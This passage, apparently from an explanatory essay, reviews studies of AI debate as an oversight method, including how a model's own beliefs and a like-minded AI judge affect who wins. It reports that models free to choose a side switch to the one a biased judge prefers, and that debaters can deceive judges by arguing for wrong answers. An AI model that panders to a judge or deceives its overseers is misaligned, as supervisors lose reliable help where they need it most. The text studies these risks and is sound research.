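Among Schwardmann and colleagues' human debaters, those whose beliefs already favored their assigned side scored slightly higher, though the evidence was borderline. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, looked for the same effect in four AI models, using moral dilemmas and matters of opinion with no agreed answer. They asked each model every question five times and took its most common answer as its belief. They dropped questions on which any model's answer changed after a rewording, leaving 145 of 300. The models then debated both sides before an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

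All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they believed. Yet another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without knowing what the debaters believed and rated those that went against their beliefs as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to contain more evidence. Drawing on research on human liars, Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one does not believe may take more elaborate arguments, but they are unsure whether this explanation applies to AI.

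A simpler explanation is that the judge agreed with the debaters. In debates where both sides spoke at once, it chose the same answer to a given question about 85 per cent of the time, regardless of which models were arguing or which side each took. If models with similar training hold similar moral views, the judge would often already favour the side the debaters believed, and that side could win with weaker arguments. Comparing debaters that hold opposite beliefs on the same question would help separate the debaters' skill from the judge's agreement with them. The result points in the same direction as the human pattern, but it does not show that belief makes a model argue better.

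Models that could choose their side frequently switched to the one they expected the judge to prefer when the researchers described a judge whose views conflicted with the model's own. They did so much less often when they knew nothing about the judge. This supports the worry that debaters free to choose would defend a biased judge's mistake instead of correcting it.

If models do argue better for what they believe, experiments that assign sides may overstate how well debate works. In Michael and colleagues' study, when a single adviser argued for the wrong answer, human advisers fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time and GPT-4 only 13 per cent. Michael and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's training in honesty made it bad at deceiving people. A model trained to win debates could be better at it.

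Belief could also help the wrong side. Suppose a model is right on 90 per cent of questions, 60 per cent of debates go to the side it believes, and truth has no other advantage. The judge would then be right in 58 per cent of debates overall, which looks like modest evidence for debate. But on the questions the model gets wrong, where a supervisor most needs help, the judge would be right only 40 per cent of the time.
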